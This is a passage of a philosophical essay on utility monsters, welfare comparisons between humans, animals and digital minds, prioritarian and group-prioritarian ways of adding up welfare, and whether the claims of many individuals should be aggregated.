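A forum post written for Arb Research, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, argues that this list runs several claims together. A super-beneficiary is by definition an individual, but fast copying only shows that there could be a great many digital minds. They could produce most of the world's welfare even if no single one were more efficient than a human, and even if the whole group were no more efficient than humanity. The post acknowledges that Shulman and Bostrom may have put reproduction in the wrong section,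 and their abstract does distinguish collective benefits from individual ones.

The objection seems right, and a similar one applies to a low cost of living, which makes a being a super-beneficiary but doesn't give it any more to lose by dying.

The Arb Research post also gives reasons to doubt some of the paths. A mind that never tired of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it. This could still be an excellent life under hedonism, but it could be worse than an ordinary human life under an objective-list theory that values balance. The same goes for a mind that devoted itself entirely to achievement and had no friends.

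In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad avoid the confusion by defining super-beneficiaries by each individual's capacity for welfare. They asked experts what share of all digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would come from minds with over 1,000 times a typical human's capacity. Many of those who gave reasons for doubt thought ten years was too short for the necessary breakthroughs, and others saw no commercial reason to build such minds. The experts also estimated how long it would take for all digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of a thousand, a million, a billion or a trillion humans (*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, 2026), which could happen through numbers alone, without any super-beneficiaries.

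### Putting two species on one scale

All of this assumes someone can compare the welfare of different beings. Economists often work out a person's utilities from their choices between gambles, using a method from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. For example, they might set the utility of dying now at 0 and the utility of the best life the person could have at 1. If the person would be equally happy to keep their present life or take a gamble with an 80% chance of the best life and a 20% chance of death, their present life has a utility of 0.8.

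The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary. If we replace each utility u with a × u + b, where a is positive, the new numbers describe the same choices. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit use different numbers for the same temperatures.

The zero point, b, makes no difference in the planets case, because h is the utility of living minus the utility of dying, and b cancels. It would matter for Parfit's Z, which requires deciding at what point a life stops being worth living. The scale, a, matters in both cases. Multiplying every human's utilities by 100 multiplies h by 100, even though no human's preferences have changed.

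For this reason, the economist Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that comparing different people's utilities "has no meaning". As *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) recounts, John Harsanyi took the opposite view in 1955 and argued for adding them up. Suppose that each individual's preferences over gambles are consistent, that society's are too, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Harsanyi's theorem is that society's utility W must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities:

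W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, as Shulman and Bostrom point out. Choosing the weights is the same problem as choosing the scales, since tripling someone's weight has the same effect as tripling their utilities. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) gives an example in which tripling some people's utilities changes which option has the highest average. No data about choices could show whether the tripling was correct, so the person doing the calculation has to decide.

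The same thing can happen with ten planets. Suppose we use choices between gambles to rate each being's present life on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for that being's own best life. Suppose also that a human's present life rates 0.8 and a non-human's rates 0.4.

| How wide the two scales are | h | 10 × s | What maximises the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same width | 0.8 | 4 | Letting the humans die |
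| The human scale is 3 times as wide | 2.4 | 4 | Letting the humans die |
| The human scale is 10 times as wide | 8 | 4 | Killing the non-humans |
| The non-human scale is 10 times as wide | 0.8 | 40 | Letting the humans die |

The verdict changes when the human scale becomes more than five times as wide. But everyone's choices are the same in all four rows, so a human who claims that the third row is correct needs evidence other than those choices.

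One response is to use the first row for everyone. "Equal say" methods give each being's preferences the same overall influence, for example by making every scale the same width. This rules out Nozick's monster, because if nobody can lose more than 1, a single being can never outweigh two others who each lose everything. It doesn't rule out Parfit's population monster, because each member adds its own share. It also doesn't always protect the non-humans. If their present lives were at 0.05 on their own scale, ten planets of them would lose only 0.5, compared with the humans' 0.8.

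Shulman and Bostrom object that equal say could give a digital thermostat as much weight as a person. Equal say also ignores the emotional signs that people use to judge how strongly someone wants something. And it may not be a deal everyone would accept, because powerful beings with good alternatives get no more weight than powerless ones. Setting weights by bargaining would fix that, but Shulman and Bostrom worry that this comes close to "might makes right".

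A hedonist can ignore choices and try to compare feelings directly. A commenter on the Arb Research post starts with two identical brains, which presumably feel the same things in the same circumstances. If some of the pain-causing neurons in one brain were made less sensitive, that brain would probably feel less pain from the same injury. A series of such changes might allow a comparison between two quite different brains, but only if every change shifts the intensity of pain in the same direction or someone can measure the effect of each change. The commenter thinks this would almost never work for two animal species. Even where it worked, it might show only that one pain is worse than another, not how much worse.

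The post leans towards the view that every mind capable of pleasure and pain has the same maximum intensity of each. The commenter replied that one person's worst suffering might be 20 times as intense as their greatest pleasure, while another's was 40 times as intense. Two such people couldn't have both the same maximum pleasure and the same maximum pain. The post's author agreed that this probably refutes the simple version of the idea.

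### Estimating welfare ranges

Comparing species with numbers is therefore partly guesswork, but people who fund animal charities have to do it somehow. The research organisation Rethink Priorities made the most thorough attempt so far. *Rethink Priorities' Welfare Range Estimates* (Fischer, 2023) gives the welfare ranges of 11 farmed species as fractions of the human range. An animal's welfare range is the difference between the best and worst it can feel at any one time.

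The team assumed that hedonism is true and that a given amount of welfare counts the same in every species. Nobody can measure the intensity of an animal's feelings directly, so the team asked what pleasure and pain are for. If feelings help animals to learn and make decisions by weighing options, then animals that do so in more complex ways may have a wider range of feelings. The team searched the scientific literature for more than 100 signs of this, put the results into several models and used simulations to combine them. It then adjusted for how fast each species might experience time and for the chance that it isn't sentient at all.

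The project's book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, later revised the figures, and the team now stands behind only the book's numbers.

| Species | 2023 median (human = 1) | 2023 range, 5th to 95th percentile | Mean in the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 | 0.44 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 | 0.40 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 | 0.27 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 | 0.24 |
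| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 | 0.27 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 | 0.073 |

The revised shrimp figure is almost nine times the old one because the method changed, including the choice of models. The 2023 figures left out a model on which all species have equal ranges, because critics could say it was biased in favour of animals. The book gave that model a weight of 10%, with 30% for a model based on neurons and 60% for one that adds up 48 behavioural signs.

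A single average also hides how much estimates vary between approaches. *How important is animal welfare as an issue?* uses an average of 40% for a chicken's potential for welfare relative to a human's, but the figure could be 3%, 95% or 100% depending on the approach.

In *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* (2026), Brobin lists several weaknesses in the project. Researchers have hardly studied some species, so a low score may only reflect a lack of research. The behavioural model treats most traits as present or absent, so shrimp and bonobos both count as social even though bonobo societies are probably far more complex. Many neurons may have nothing to do with feeling. And if traits multiply each other's effects instead of adding to them, the results would be very different.

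Fischer replied that he agreed with all these limitations and had never taken the precise numbers very seriously. He said the errors go in both directions, since better data would probably raise the figures for fish and flies, while grading traits by degree would lower some figures. He called the models toy models that make sense only alongside more general reasons for expecting small differences between species. The team's policy was not to assume any difference it couldn't justify. Fischer also thinks people should have just as little confidence in the alternatives.

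A different objection applies to nearly all of the evidence. *The acuity problem* distinguishes how many levels of pain and pleasure a being can tell apart from how intense its most extreme ones are. Its example is an imagined man, Loïc, who can feel slight discomfort and excruciating agony but nothing in between. He has very few levels but a full human range. A being with trillions of levels might never feel anything worse than a pinprick.

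Complex decisions are a reason to expect more levels of pain. If mild hunger and the fear of drowning felt equally bad to an ant, it might risk drowning to reach a leaf it doesn't urgently need. Evolution could correct this by adding a level of pain between the existing ones or a worse one at the top. Either would improve the ant's decisions, but only the worse pain would widen the range of pain it can feel. The number of levels and the range may tend to increase together, but nobody knows how closely.

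### What this suggests about an unknown species

The sapient inhabitants of another planet would be harder to compare with humans than any farmed animal is. Comparisons between vertebrates are more believable because their brains have a common origin. The commenter who imagined altering brains one step at a time was already doubtful about comparing vertebrates with insects, because their last common ancestor was probably not conscious. Beings from another planet would presumably share no ancestor with humans, and might not have neurons to count. Fischer and Sebo's *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons* calls comparisons between beings made of different materials, such as humans and AI systems, important and difficult, but "potentially tractable".

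According to *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants*, Fischer thinks the method doesn't apply to silkworms or to anything equally simple or simpler. Sapient beings raise a different problem because they would have nearly all of the traits on the list. They learn, plan and make complicated decisions, so a model that adds up traits would put them close to humans. It couldn't detect a further hundredfold difference in how intensely they feel.

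The estimates make a hundredfold difference look surprising. If h = 100s came from intensity alone, each non-human's welfare range would be 0.01 on the human scale, which is below the 2023 median for black soldier flies. That median includes a discount for the chance that flies feel nothing. Nobody doubts that the non-humans in the planets case are sentient, so a fairer comparison would remove the discount, which would put the flies even further above them.

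However, the result depends on the model. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Brobin's post, found that the book's figures fit a simple formula fairly well, in which welfare range is proportional to the number of neurons raised to the power 0.188. Under that formula, a creature with two neurons, about 40 billion times fewer than a human, would have a hundredth of a human's welfare range. But Grilo considers exponents from 0 to 2 reasonable, and with an exponent of 2, a creature with a tenth as many neurons as a human would have a hundredth of the range.

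Lifespan, which anyone can measure, is a better basis for claiming that humans have a hundred times more at stake. Fischer's figures describe intensity at a moment, so comparing whole lives requires multiplying them by time. If an animal has half the human range and lives 10 years, while a human lives 80, the animal has a sixteenth of the human's total capacity. For the planets case, the relevant time is how long each being has left, as in the example of 40 years against five months.

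Averaging over uncertainty about intensity doesn't settle the question either, because the same beliefs can lead to opposite conclusions depending on the unit. Suppose someone is 99% sure that h = s and gives a 1% chance to h = 10,000s. If they use a non-human's loss as the unit, the expected value of h is about 101 and the loss of ten planets is 10, so killing the non-humans comes out better. If they use a human's loss as the unit, the expected value of s is about 0.99 and the loss of ten planets is 9.9, so letting the humans die comes out better.

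## Would another way of adding up welfare protect the victims?

So far, every unit of welfare has counted equally, whoever receives it. Prioritarians instead hold that a gain in welfare matters more the worse off its recipient is, so a monster that is already much happier than its victims should have a weaker claim to benefit at their expense.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives the standard formula. Where utilitarians add up everyone's welfare, w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ, prioritarians add up a function of it:

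g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

The function g always rises, so extra welfare always adds to the score. It is also concave, meaning that each extra unit adds less than the one before. The square root is a simple example. Suppose one outcome gives two people 81 and 25 units of lifetime welfare, and another gives them 50 each. The first has the greater total, 106 against 100. But the square roots add up to 14 in the first and about 14.14 in the second, so a prioritarian who uses square roots prefers the equal outcome.

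Prioritarianism is a family of views that differ in how sharply their concave functions bend. Parfit brought it to prominence in a 1991 lecture, using the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of a parent with one healthy child and one seriously ill child. In Parfit's version, the healthy child's welfare is 25 and the ill child's is 9 if the family moves to the suburbs, compared with 20 and 10 if they move to the city. Although the ill child is better off in the city, the suburbs have the higher total when we add the square roots or logarithms of these numbers. With the function −1/w, which bends more sharply, the city's total is slightly higher.

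Utilitarians have a strong objection involving risk. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two people gets 80 units and which gets 20, so each can expect 50 on average. The alternative is 49 each for certain. Both people can expect more from the coin toss, but however it lands, a prioritarian who uses square roots will think the result worse than 49 each. So prioritarians must choose either an option that is worse for everyone in expectation or a gamble whose result they are certain to regret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that anyone who thinks it better to even out a fixed amount of welfare faces the same problem.

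Another objection is that prioritarianism might be utilitarianism under another name, since someone could call g(w) a person's welfare and add it up. The usual reply is that we must settle how to measure welfare before we decide how to rank outcomes. This is reasonable among humans, but nobody has a measure that covers both humans and an unknown species. Without one, it is hard to tell whether two people disagree about how much the non-humans have to lose or about how much priority to give them.

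### Does priority stop a happy monster?

Other ways of adding up welfare can reduce the monster's share. In the earlier example, one monster was 100 times better than each of 99 ordinary people at turning resources into welfare, and maximising total welfare gave it 99% of the resources. If we instead maximise the sum of the square roots of welfare, shares are proportional to a^(2/3) rather than a², and the monster gets about 18%. If we maximise the sum of the logarithms, the monster's greater efficiency doesn't affect the shares, and everyone gets 1%.

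But under the square-root rule, a sufficiently efficient monster could still take any share short of everything. A being with an efficiency of about 970,000 would take 99% from the same 99 people. The rule means a monster must be more efficient, but it doesn't rule one out, because square roots rise without limit.

Stroppa's *The Monstrous Conclusion* turns this into a test for theories about which populations are better. The Monstrous Conclusion is that, for any population, there is a better one consisting of a single individual. Stroppa imagines a hundred billion people with deep friendships, fulfilling projects and no pain. Total utilitarianism implies that one sufficiently happy being, alone, would be better. So does a prioritarian theory that adds up the square roots of individuals' welfare, although the being needs to be much happier. To outweigh 8 billion people with equal lives, it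 would need more than 8 billion times one person's welfare under total utilitarianism, and more than 6.4 × 10^19 times under the square-root rule.

In this comparison nobody takes anything from anyone, and a being who exists alone cannot be unequal to others. So if the Monstrous Conclusion still seems absurd, neither rights nor inequality can explain why. Parfit's doubt that we can imagine such a life still applies, but Stroppa replies that people can understand the claim that no amount of welfare would be enough, even if they can't picture the amounts.

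Stroppa's solution is to give g a ceiling that it approaches but never reaches. An example is g(w) = 1 − e^(−w/10). A life with 10 units of welfare scores about 0.63, and every life scores less than 1, however good it is. Two people with 10 units each score about 1.26 in total, so a population of just those two is better than a population of one monster, however high the monster's welfare.

The drawback of the ceiling is that giving one unit to someone with nothing outweighs any gain, however large, for someone who already has 24. Under the square-root rule, giving that unit outweighs giving 2,000 units to someone who already has a million, but not giving them 2,002. Stroppa finds the ceiling's result troubling but accepts it, arguing that prioritarians already let small gains for the badly off outweigh enormous gains for the well off.

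A ceiling by itself also doesn't protect the non-humans in the planets case, where the advantage might be only a hundredfold. If only a godlike being would come near the ceiling, g is almost a straight line over the range of ordinary lives, and the verdicts there will be nearly the same as total utilitarianism's. The non-humans' protection depends on how sharply g bends at the levels of welfare they and the humans actually have.

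Their pasts matter because g applies to whole lives. If nobody has had any welfare yet, the square-root rule favours killing ten planets only when h is more than 100s, compared with 10s under the plain sum. But suppose everyone has already had 25 units, and each human would get another 100 and each non-human another 1. Saving a human then adds √125 − √25 (about 6.2), while saving a non-human adds √26 − √25 (about 0.1). The human counts for about 62 non-humans, so the rule favours killing all ten planets. If the non-humans had had no welfare so far, saving one would add 1, and the rule would favour letting the humans die.

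Prioritarianism also has trouble with populations of different sizes. Under the ceiling function, 128 people with a tenth of a unit each are better than two people with 10 units each, although their total welfare is only 12.8 against 20. In Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, by contrast, the huge population has more total welfare. *The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism* describes the general complaint that prioritarians seem committed to spreading welfare thinly over more and worse-off people. Stroppa responds by combining the ceiling with other rules, for example by requiring a life to be well above barely worth living before it improves a population.

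### The worst off, the average and having enough

Under some theories, gains to the better off cannot outweigh losses to the worst off, which protects the victims from happy monsters. As Barrett defines the maximin principle, one outcome is more just than another if its worst-off individual is better off. If the worst off do equally well in both outcomes, leximin compares the second worst off, and so on.

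In the example with 99 ordinary people, maximin gives everyone equal welfare, so Nozick's monster gets only a ten-thousandth of the resources that each ordinary person gets. But if the monster also has the constant torment described earlier, which lowers its welfare by 2,000, maximin gives it all 100 units of resources. Its welfare is then −1,000, still below the zero that everyone else is left with.

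The being doesn't have to be good at using resources. If its efficiency were 0.01, receiving everything would raise its welfare only from −2,000 to −1,999.9, but maximin would still require this. Total utilitarianism would give it almost nothing. Maximin therefore has a different kind of monster, one that remains the worst off however much it receives and barely benefits from help. In *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) argued against the philosopher John Rawls that the principle leads to absurd decisions, and this looks like one of them.

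In the planets case, maximin ranks outcomes only by the worst life in each, so the number of planets and everyone else's welfare make no difference.

Maximising average welfare protects the victims of Nozick's monster no better than maximising the total. If the number of individuals is fixed, the average is the total divided by a constant, so the same choice maximises both. With killing, the result depends on whose welfare is averaged. If the average includes everyone who has ever lived, the condition for killing is still h > N × s. Parfit objected that, on this version, whether to have a child could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. If the average includes only the survivors, killing anyone with below-average welfare raises it. This could justify wiping out a thousand planets to save 8 billion humans who were only slightly happier.

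Another option is to count how many people have enough. Since a monster is only one individual, two people with enough outweigh any monster. This would protect ten planets whose inhabitants all have enough, but inhabitants just below the line for having enough would not be counted. Versions that give absolute priority to everyone below the line avoid that result, but Stroppa objects that they still treat two almost equally happy people completely differently, because a tiny gain for the one just below the line outweighs any gain for the one just above it.

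### A monster in agony

Chappell thinks that many people who reject Nozick's monster would change their minds if the monster were suffering. His Negative Utility Monster is the tormented being mentioned earlier, which can't die. Suppose it competes with humans for a large pile of resources that nobody owns. Anything that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare the monster a year of torture. Under total utilitarianism, the monster should get the whole pile, and Chappell finds this plausibly correct.

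The example works only if the monster can't be killed. When Chappell first described it on his blog in 2018, a commenter pointed out that killing it would end its suffering and leave more cake for everyone else. Chappell agreed that he had to rule this out.

He then makes the case harder by supposing that the resources already belong to people, some of whom will die without them. There will be no future generations whatever happens, so humanity can either enjoy its last few years or end early to relieve the monster. Chappell admits that the utilitarian verdict is much less obvious here, but he still thinks it is defensible. He suggests that objectors may be biased towards the status quo, favouring themselves over the monster merely because they happen to own what it needs. In his view, losing one's life is a great harm, but a smaller one than centuries of torture.

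*Bottomless Pits of Suffering*, a Slate Star Codex blog post, suggests why people might still resist. The people of a prosperous town happily contribute a few dollars for anyone who falls sick. Then an explorer finds a pit on the outskirts where hundreds of people live in endless misery, and the gods of the pit agree to release some of them. According to the post, utilitarianism is frightening because it can require people to make their whole familiar world worse for the sake of somewhere they would otherwise never think about. This describes the reluctance well but may not justify it, since the prisoners' suffering is just as bad whether or not anyone has found the pit.

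If the suffering monster really is less objectionable than the happy one, something other than one individual outweighing everybody must explain the difference. Chappell offers two explanations. People may be unable to imagine a being with unlimited happiness, so they imagine one that gets only a bit happier as it eats everyone. They are right that feeding this being would be terrible, but total utilitarianism also implies this, because total welfare would fall. Alternatively, some people may imagine the monster correctly and still object because it is already well off. Their objection is then prioritarian, and it is no more damaging to utilitarianism than any other example that supports giving priority to the worse off.

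The second explanation seems incomplete. Stroppa's single happy being competes with people whose lives are already excellent. Preferring the people feels more like valuing many good lives above a single one, however good, than like giving priority to the needy.

Chappell also discusses an example, suggested by an anonymous referee, where someone might want to spread benefits more widely than prioritarians do. The monster is at a welfare level of −220 and nine other people are at −200. Ten units of a resource are available, and each can relieve two points of suffering for the monster or one for anyone else.

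| Who gets the ten units | The monster ends at | Each of the nine ends at | Total relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit each | −218 | −199 | 11 |
| All ten to the monster | −200 | −200 | 20 |

The bottom row is better under total utilitarianism, prioritarianism and maximin. Anyone who prefers the top row must think it is fairer for everyone to get something. Chappell doubts this, because treating people the same is fair only when they have the same needs, and the monster needs more. He concedes he might be wrong, but thinks hardly anyone's intuition about the case is strong enough to refute utilitarianism.

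His prioritarian explanation creates a new problem, which he credits to an unpublished paper by the philosopher Theron Pummer. A "priority monster" is so much worse off than everyone else that the slightest relief for it could justify great harm to all of them. This can happen under the ceiling function, even though that function stops every happy monster. If the monster is at −220 and everyone else is at 10, one point of relief for the monster outweighs a one-point loss for each of 8 billion people. Under total utilitarianism, it wouldn't outweigh a one-point loss for each of two people.

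A prioritarian could limit how much extra weight a badly off being gets, for example to three times what a well-off person gets. The priority monster would then be only a little more demanding than under total utilitarianism. But two beings in agony would get almost equal weight even if one suffered far more, which is not what most prioritarians want.

### Replacing humanity one person at a time

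A rule that protects victims from a single utility monster may not protect them from a population of happier beings. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, supposes that the resources needed for one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times the human's welfare. "Beneficent replacement" is the principle that replacing the human with the ten always makes a population better.

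In a future where 100 humans use all the available resources, swapping one human for ten super-beneficiaries gives a better population according to the principle. The same is true of a second swap. After 100 swaps there are 1,000 super-beneficiaries and no humans, and if each swap is an improvement, the last population is better than the first.

Under the most common views, every step is acceptable. If each step replaces a human who has one unit of welfare with ten beings who have 100 units each, the total rises because 1,000 units replace one. The average rises too, because each new being has more welfare than the human did. Under the square-root rule, a score of 1 becomes 10 × √100, or 100. Putting a ceiling on g doesn't protect the humans, because the ten beings who replace each of them are all at least as happy. Stroppa's solution would therefore save humanity from one monster but not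 from a large enough number of them.

A strict "person-affecting" view blocks the argument. On this view, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone, and a being who would otherwise never have existed isn't made better off. But Hong thinks this goes too far. Suppose that exploiting the environment would raise everyone's welfare today from 100 to 110, and that the people born later would have 50. Conserving it would lead to different people being born, who would have 100. On the strict view, exploiting isn't worse, since it harms nobody who would otherwise have existed.

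Hong proposes to apply priority to groups as well. Under group prioritarianism, we add up the welfare within each group, apply a concave function to each group's total, and then add the results:

g(total welfare of humans) + g(total welfare of super-beneficiaries)

In Hong's view, extra welfare for a group's members counts for less as the group's total grows. One of Hong's examples is a choice between a nature reserve, where 100 polar bears would each have 5 units of welfare a year, and a shopping mall that would wipe out the bears but give 1,000 humans an extra unit each a year. The mall would add 1,000 units a year and remove only 500, but many people would still choose the reserve. Hong wants to explain this judgement using welfare alone, on the grounds that the bears as a group are much worse off, though people might instead make it because they value biodiversity for its own sake.

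To see what humanity would get, let x be the percentage of resources that goes to humans and y the percentage that goes to super-beneficiaries, who get 1,000 times as much welfare from each unit. With square roots, the best division maximises

√x + √(1,000y), where x + y = 100

The score is highest when the super-beneficiaries' share, y, is 1,000 times the humans' share, x, because moving a little from one group to the other then makes no difference. Humans therefore get about 0.1% and super-beneficiaries about 99.9%. If g is a logarithm, the factor of 1,000 only adds a constant to the score, so the best division is even.

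The square-root version gives humanity only limited protection. If a million humans were using all the resources, and super-beneficiaries already existed as a group, the rule would favour replacing all but about a thousand of the humans. A logarithmic version would save half of the million. Hong's argument doesn't establish which function is right, so the theory gives a reason not to replace everyone but doesn't determine how many humans should remain.

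### What counts as a group?

What group prioritarianism implies depends on how groups are defined, but it doesn't rule out replacement at either extreme. If each individual is a separate group, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism. If everyone belongs to one group, it has no effect on who should get resources, and the best option is whichever maximises total welfare.

Hong suggests that a grouping matters morally if it helps to explain large differences in welfare. Being a super-beneficiary, unlike having a surname that starts with K, helps to explain why a mind is so happy. A critic might try to bring back ordinary prioritarianism by grouping together everyone with exactly as much welfare as Bob. Hong replies that nobody thinks Bob's group deserves priority as a group. He accepts that this uses moral judgements to pick out the groups, and compares it to the philosopher David Lewis's account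 of statements about what would have happened. Lewis used judgements about such statements to decide which possible worlds count as similar to ours.

This is a fair way to build a theory, but it weakens the argument against replacement. If people recognise humans as a group partly because they already think humanity deserves protection, the theory organises that belief but gives doubters little reason to share it.

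The square-root rule can also reward dividing a population into groups. Suppose that a population with 1,000 units of welfare splits into bald people and everyone else, and the bald suffer slight oppression that barely reduces welfare. The score would rise from √1,000, about 32, to nearly 2 × √500, about 45. Hong calls this result ridiculous. To avoid it, he holds that populations containing different groups are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Nobody can then improve the world by inventing a group. But the oppression doesn't make the world worse either, which he admits is an unwelcome consequence.

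The same principle means that creating super-beneficiaries doesn't make the world better. But once they exist, Hong thinks it would be worse for humans to die out than for both groups to survive. Humans would be part of the world's history either way, so the two futures contain the same groups and can be compared. The principle also allows a verdict in the planets case, where all the groups already exist.

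Hong also considers a case in which the rule neglects an enormous population. The Masses have lives barely worth living, but they are so numerous that their total welfare exceeds that of the Few, a handful of extremely happy royals. If g bends sharply enough, creating one more royal with an okay life could be better than doubling the welfare of everyone in the Masses. Hong suggests either measuring a group's welfare in another way or accepting the result, since humans are the Few compared with insects. The problem arises when g has a ceiling, but not when g is a square root or a logarithm, because under either of those, doubling the larger total always adds more than one okay life adds to the smaller total.

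### Ten planets, ten species or one?

Suppose that the welfare at stake for all of humanity is k times the welfare at stake on one of ten equal planets. Adding everything up favours killing the non-humans if k is greater than 10. Group prioritarianism can require a much larger k. If each planet has its own species and each species counts as a group, the square-root rule favours killing them only if √k is greater than 10 × √1, so k must exceed 100. If a single species lives on all ten planets, √k only has to exceed √10, so the threshold for k falls back to 10. The non-humans' extra protection therefore depends on whether they belong to different species, even when the individuals and their welfare are otherwise the same.

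The table adds two more ways of counting, both using square roots.

| How the groups are counted | Killing the non-humans scores higher if |
|---|---|
| Ten non-human species, one human group | k > 100 |
| One non-human species, one human group | k > 10 |
| One non-human species, 20 equal human groups | k > 0.5 |
| Ten non-human species, one human group, each with 100 units of past welfare | k > about 10.2 |

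The result in the third row is hard to accept. If the non-humans count as one group but humans count as 20, the rule favours killing 80 billion beings to save 8 billion who have equally good lives ahead. Somebody could make this calculation in good faith, since Hong treats human minorities as groups, including Cantonese speakers in China. Dividing the non-humans just as finely would correct the problem, but it requires knowing which of their differences matter. Humans who had just discovered them would probably see a single species, even if its members saw themselves as hundreds of peoples.

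The ten species may not count as separate groups under Hong's own test. If their lives are equally good, species membership doesn't explain any difference in welfare. Hong says in a footnote that groups can be distinct without such a difference, so he could still count ten, but he would need another reason for doing so.

The last row matters because Hong wants a group's past welfare to count. He sees it as a strength that the theory can give a previously oppressed group priority even after its members have caught up. But if each group has already had 100 times as much welfare as one planet now stands to lose, the curve is nearly straight over the amounts at stake, and most of the extra protection disappears.

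Logarithms fail for a different reason. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if a group could lose all its welfare, that loss counts as infinitely bad. In the planets case, some group dies whatever happens, so the formula doesn't show which loss is worse.

### Leaving humanity 0.01%

Shulman and Bostrom reach a division similar to Hong's without changing how welfare adds up. They compare three policies for a future that humans share with digital super-beneficiaries.

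| Policy | Humans get | Super-beneficiaries get |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% |
| B | 0% | 100% |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% |

A total utilitarian likes B best but considers C about 99.99% as good. Shulman and Bostrom think C may be more than 90% as good as A from an ordinary human point of view, because digital minds could create so much wealth that 0.01% of it would be far more than humanity has now. Someone unsure which moral theory is correct or which side would win a struggle over resources therefore has good reason to prefer a higher chance of C to a gamble between A and B. Hong's square-root rule gives exactly the same division if super-beneficiaries are 10,000 times as efficient as humans, though this is probably a coincidence.

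C is easier to agree to than to maintain. Once super-beneficiaries exist, a simple utilitarian would take the last 0.01% from humans and let them perish if they were no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement. They compare humans to minorities whom people protect at considerable expense, including the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. They also ask whether it would be wrong to engineer minds to consent, since many people would object to designing children's preferences this way.

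AI Frontiers (September 2026) argues that this kind of reasoning endangers humanity. The essay describes C as giving AIs the cosmos while humans live in a terrarium, and claims that utilitarians who had to choose one side would almost certainly choose the AIs. It imagines the public voting to limit the power of AIs, and utilitarians at AI companies releasing them anyway because too much future welfare is at stake. It also quotes researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AIs would be morally superior.

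The essay is right about what total utilitarianism implies in a forced choice, but that doesn't show what people who find the theory attractive would do. The essay concedes that perhaps none of the influential employees it discusses endorse extinction, and Critch's figure is one researcher's estimate. Shulman and Bostrom also recommend C partly as a hedge against moral error, which is a reason not to act on total utilitarianism alone. Hong fears, as the essay warns, that philosophers who call replacement obligatory could threaten human survival. That fear is part of his motive for developing group prioritarianism, but it isn't evidence that the theory is true.

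C works because resources are divisible and humans need only a tiny share to live well. In the planets case, nothing can be divided, because sparing even one planet would doom the humans. If k is 50, adding up welfare favours the killing, while the square-root rule with ten species forbids it, and no policy in between is nearly acceptable under both.

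## May the claims of many individuals be added together?

Total utilitarians and prioritarians both add up figures for different individuals and disagree only about which figures to use. Some philosophers think it is a mistake to add them, either always or whenever the individuals on one side each have much less at stake than those on the other. If they are right, the inhabitants of ten planets might not outweigh humanity just because there are ten times as many of them.

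### Nobody lives through the total

A student who skips a party to study for an exam makes a sacrifice and also gets the better mark. The political philosopher John Rawls thought utilitarianism appeals to people because it applies this way of running a single life to a whole society. But in a society, as Pomona College's *Rawls and utilitarianism* explains, the rewards often go to somebody else. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls accused utilitarians of not taking the distinction between persons seriously, and philosophers now call this the separateness of persons objection.

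Nozick makes the same point when he says that there is no "social entity" to enjoy the total. He also thought that a group has no more right to sacrifice someone than any one of its members has. Essential Scholars (2022) gives the example that if Smith may not violate Jones's rights, neither may a large group that includes Smith.

Utilitarians agree that nobody experiences the total, but deny that this makes it unimportant. An essay in *Reading Nozick* (1981) points out that trading one person's loss against another's gain requires only beliefs that most people already have. They think it is worse for ten people to suffer a harm than for one to suffer a similar harm, and better for one person to benefit greatly than for another to benefit slightly.

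The forum post *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons* turns the objection against those who refuse to add claims together. Someone who cares about both Ann and Bob has two separate reasons to be glad when both survive. If saving both is no more desirable than saving one, Ann and Bob start to look like interchangeable means of satisfying a single desire.

Norcross (2009), in *Two dogmas of deontology*, thinks the objection conflates two claims. The first is that harms to different people don't add up to a worse outcome, which he considers untenable. The second is that people shouldn't decide what to do by adding up harms, even if those harms do make the outcome worse. He thinks the second claim depends on moral distinctions that nearly all consequentialists already reject, so it gives them no new reason to worry. Someone who accepts those distinctions could still believe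 that the deaths of 80 billion beings would be worse than the deaths of 8 billion, but deny that this settles whom to save.

### Taurek's coin

Taurek (1977), in *Should the numbers count?*, went further than Rawls or Nozick. In his best-known example, as *Taurek, numbers and probabilities* (2006) describes it, a man called David needs all of a limited supply of a life-saving drug, while five other people need only a fifth each. Most people would save the five. Taurek would rather toss a coin to give all six an even chance, but Lang and Lawlor (2016), in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism*, argue that he did not require rescuers to equalise everyone's chances.

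Taurek argued that suffering "is not additive". Many people's minor headaches don't give anyone a migraine, and when five people die, nobody loses more than one life. *Why the numbers should sometimes count* (Sanders, 1988) explains that Taurek wanted rescuers to consider losses *to* people and ignore the loss *of* people. Someone saving vases from a fire can count five broken vases as a greater loss than one, but Taurek thought that counting people this way treats them like objects. Sanders disagrees and thinks that numbers always matter and sometimes decide the question.

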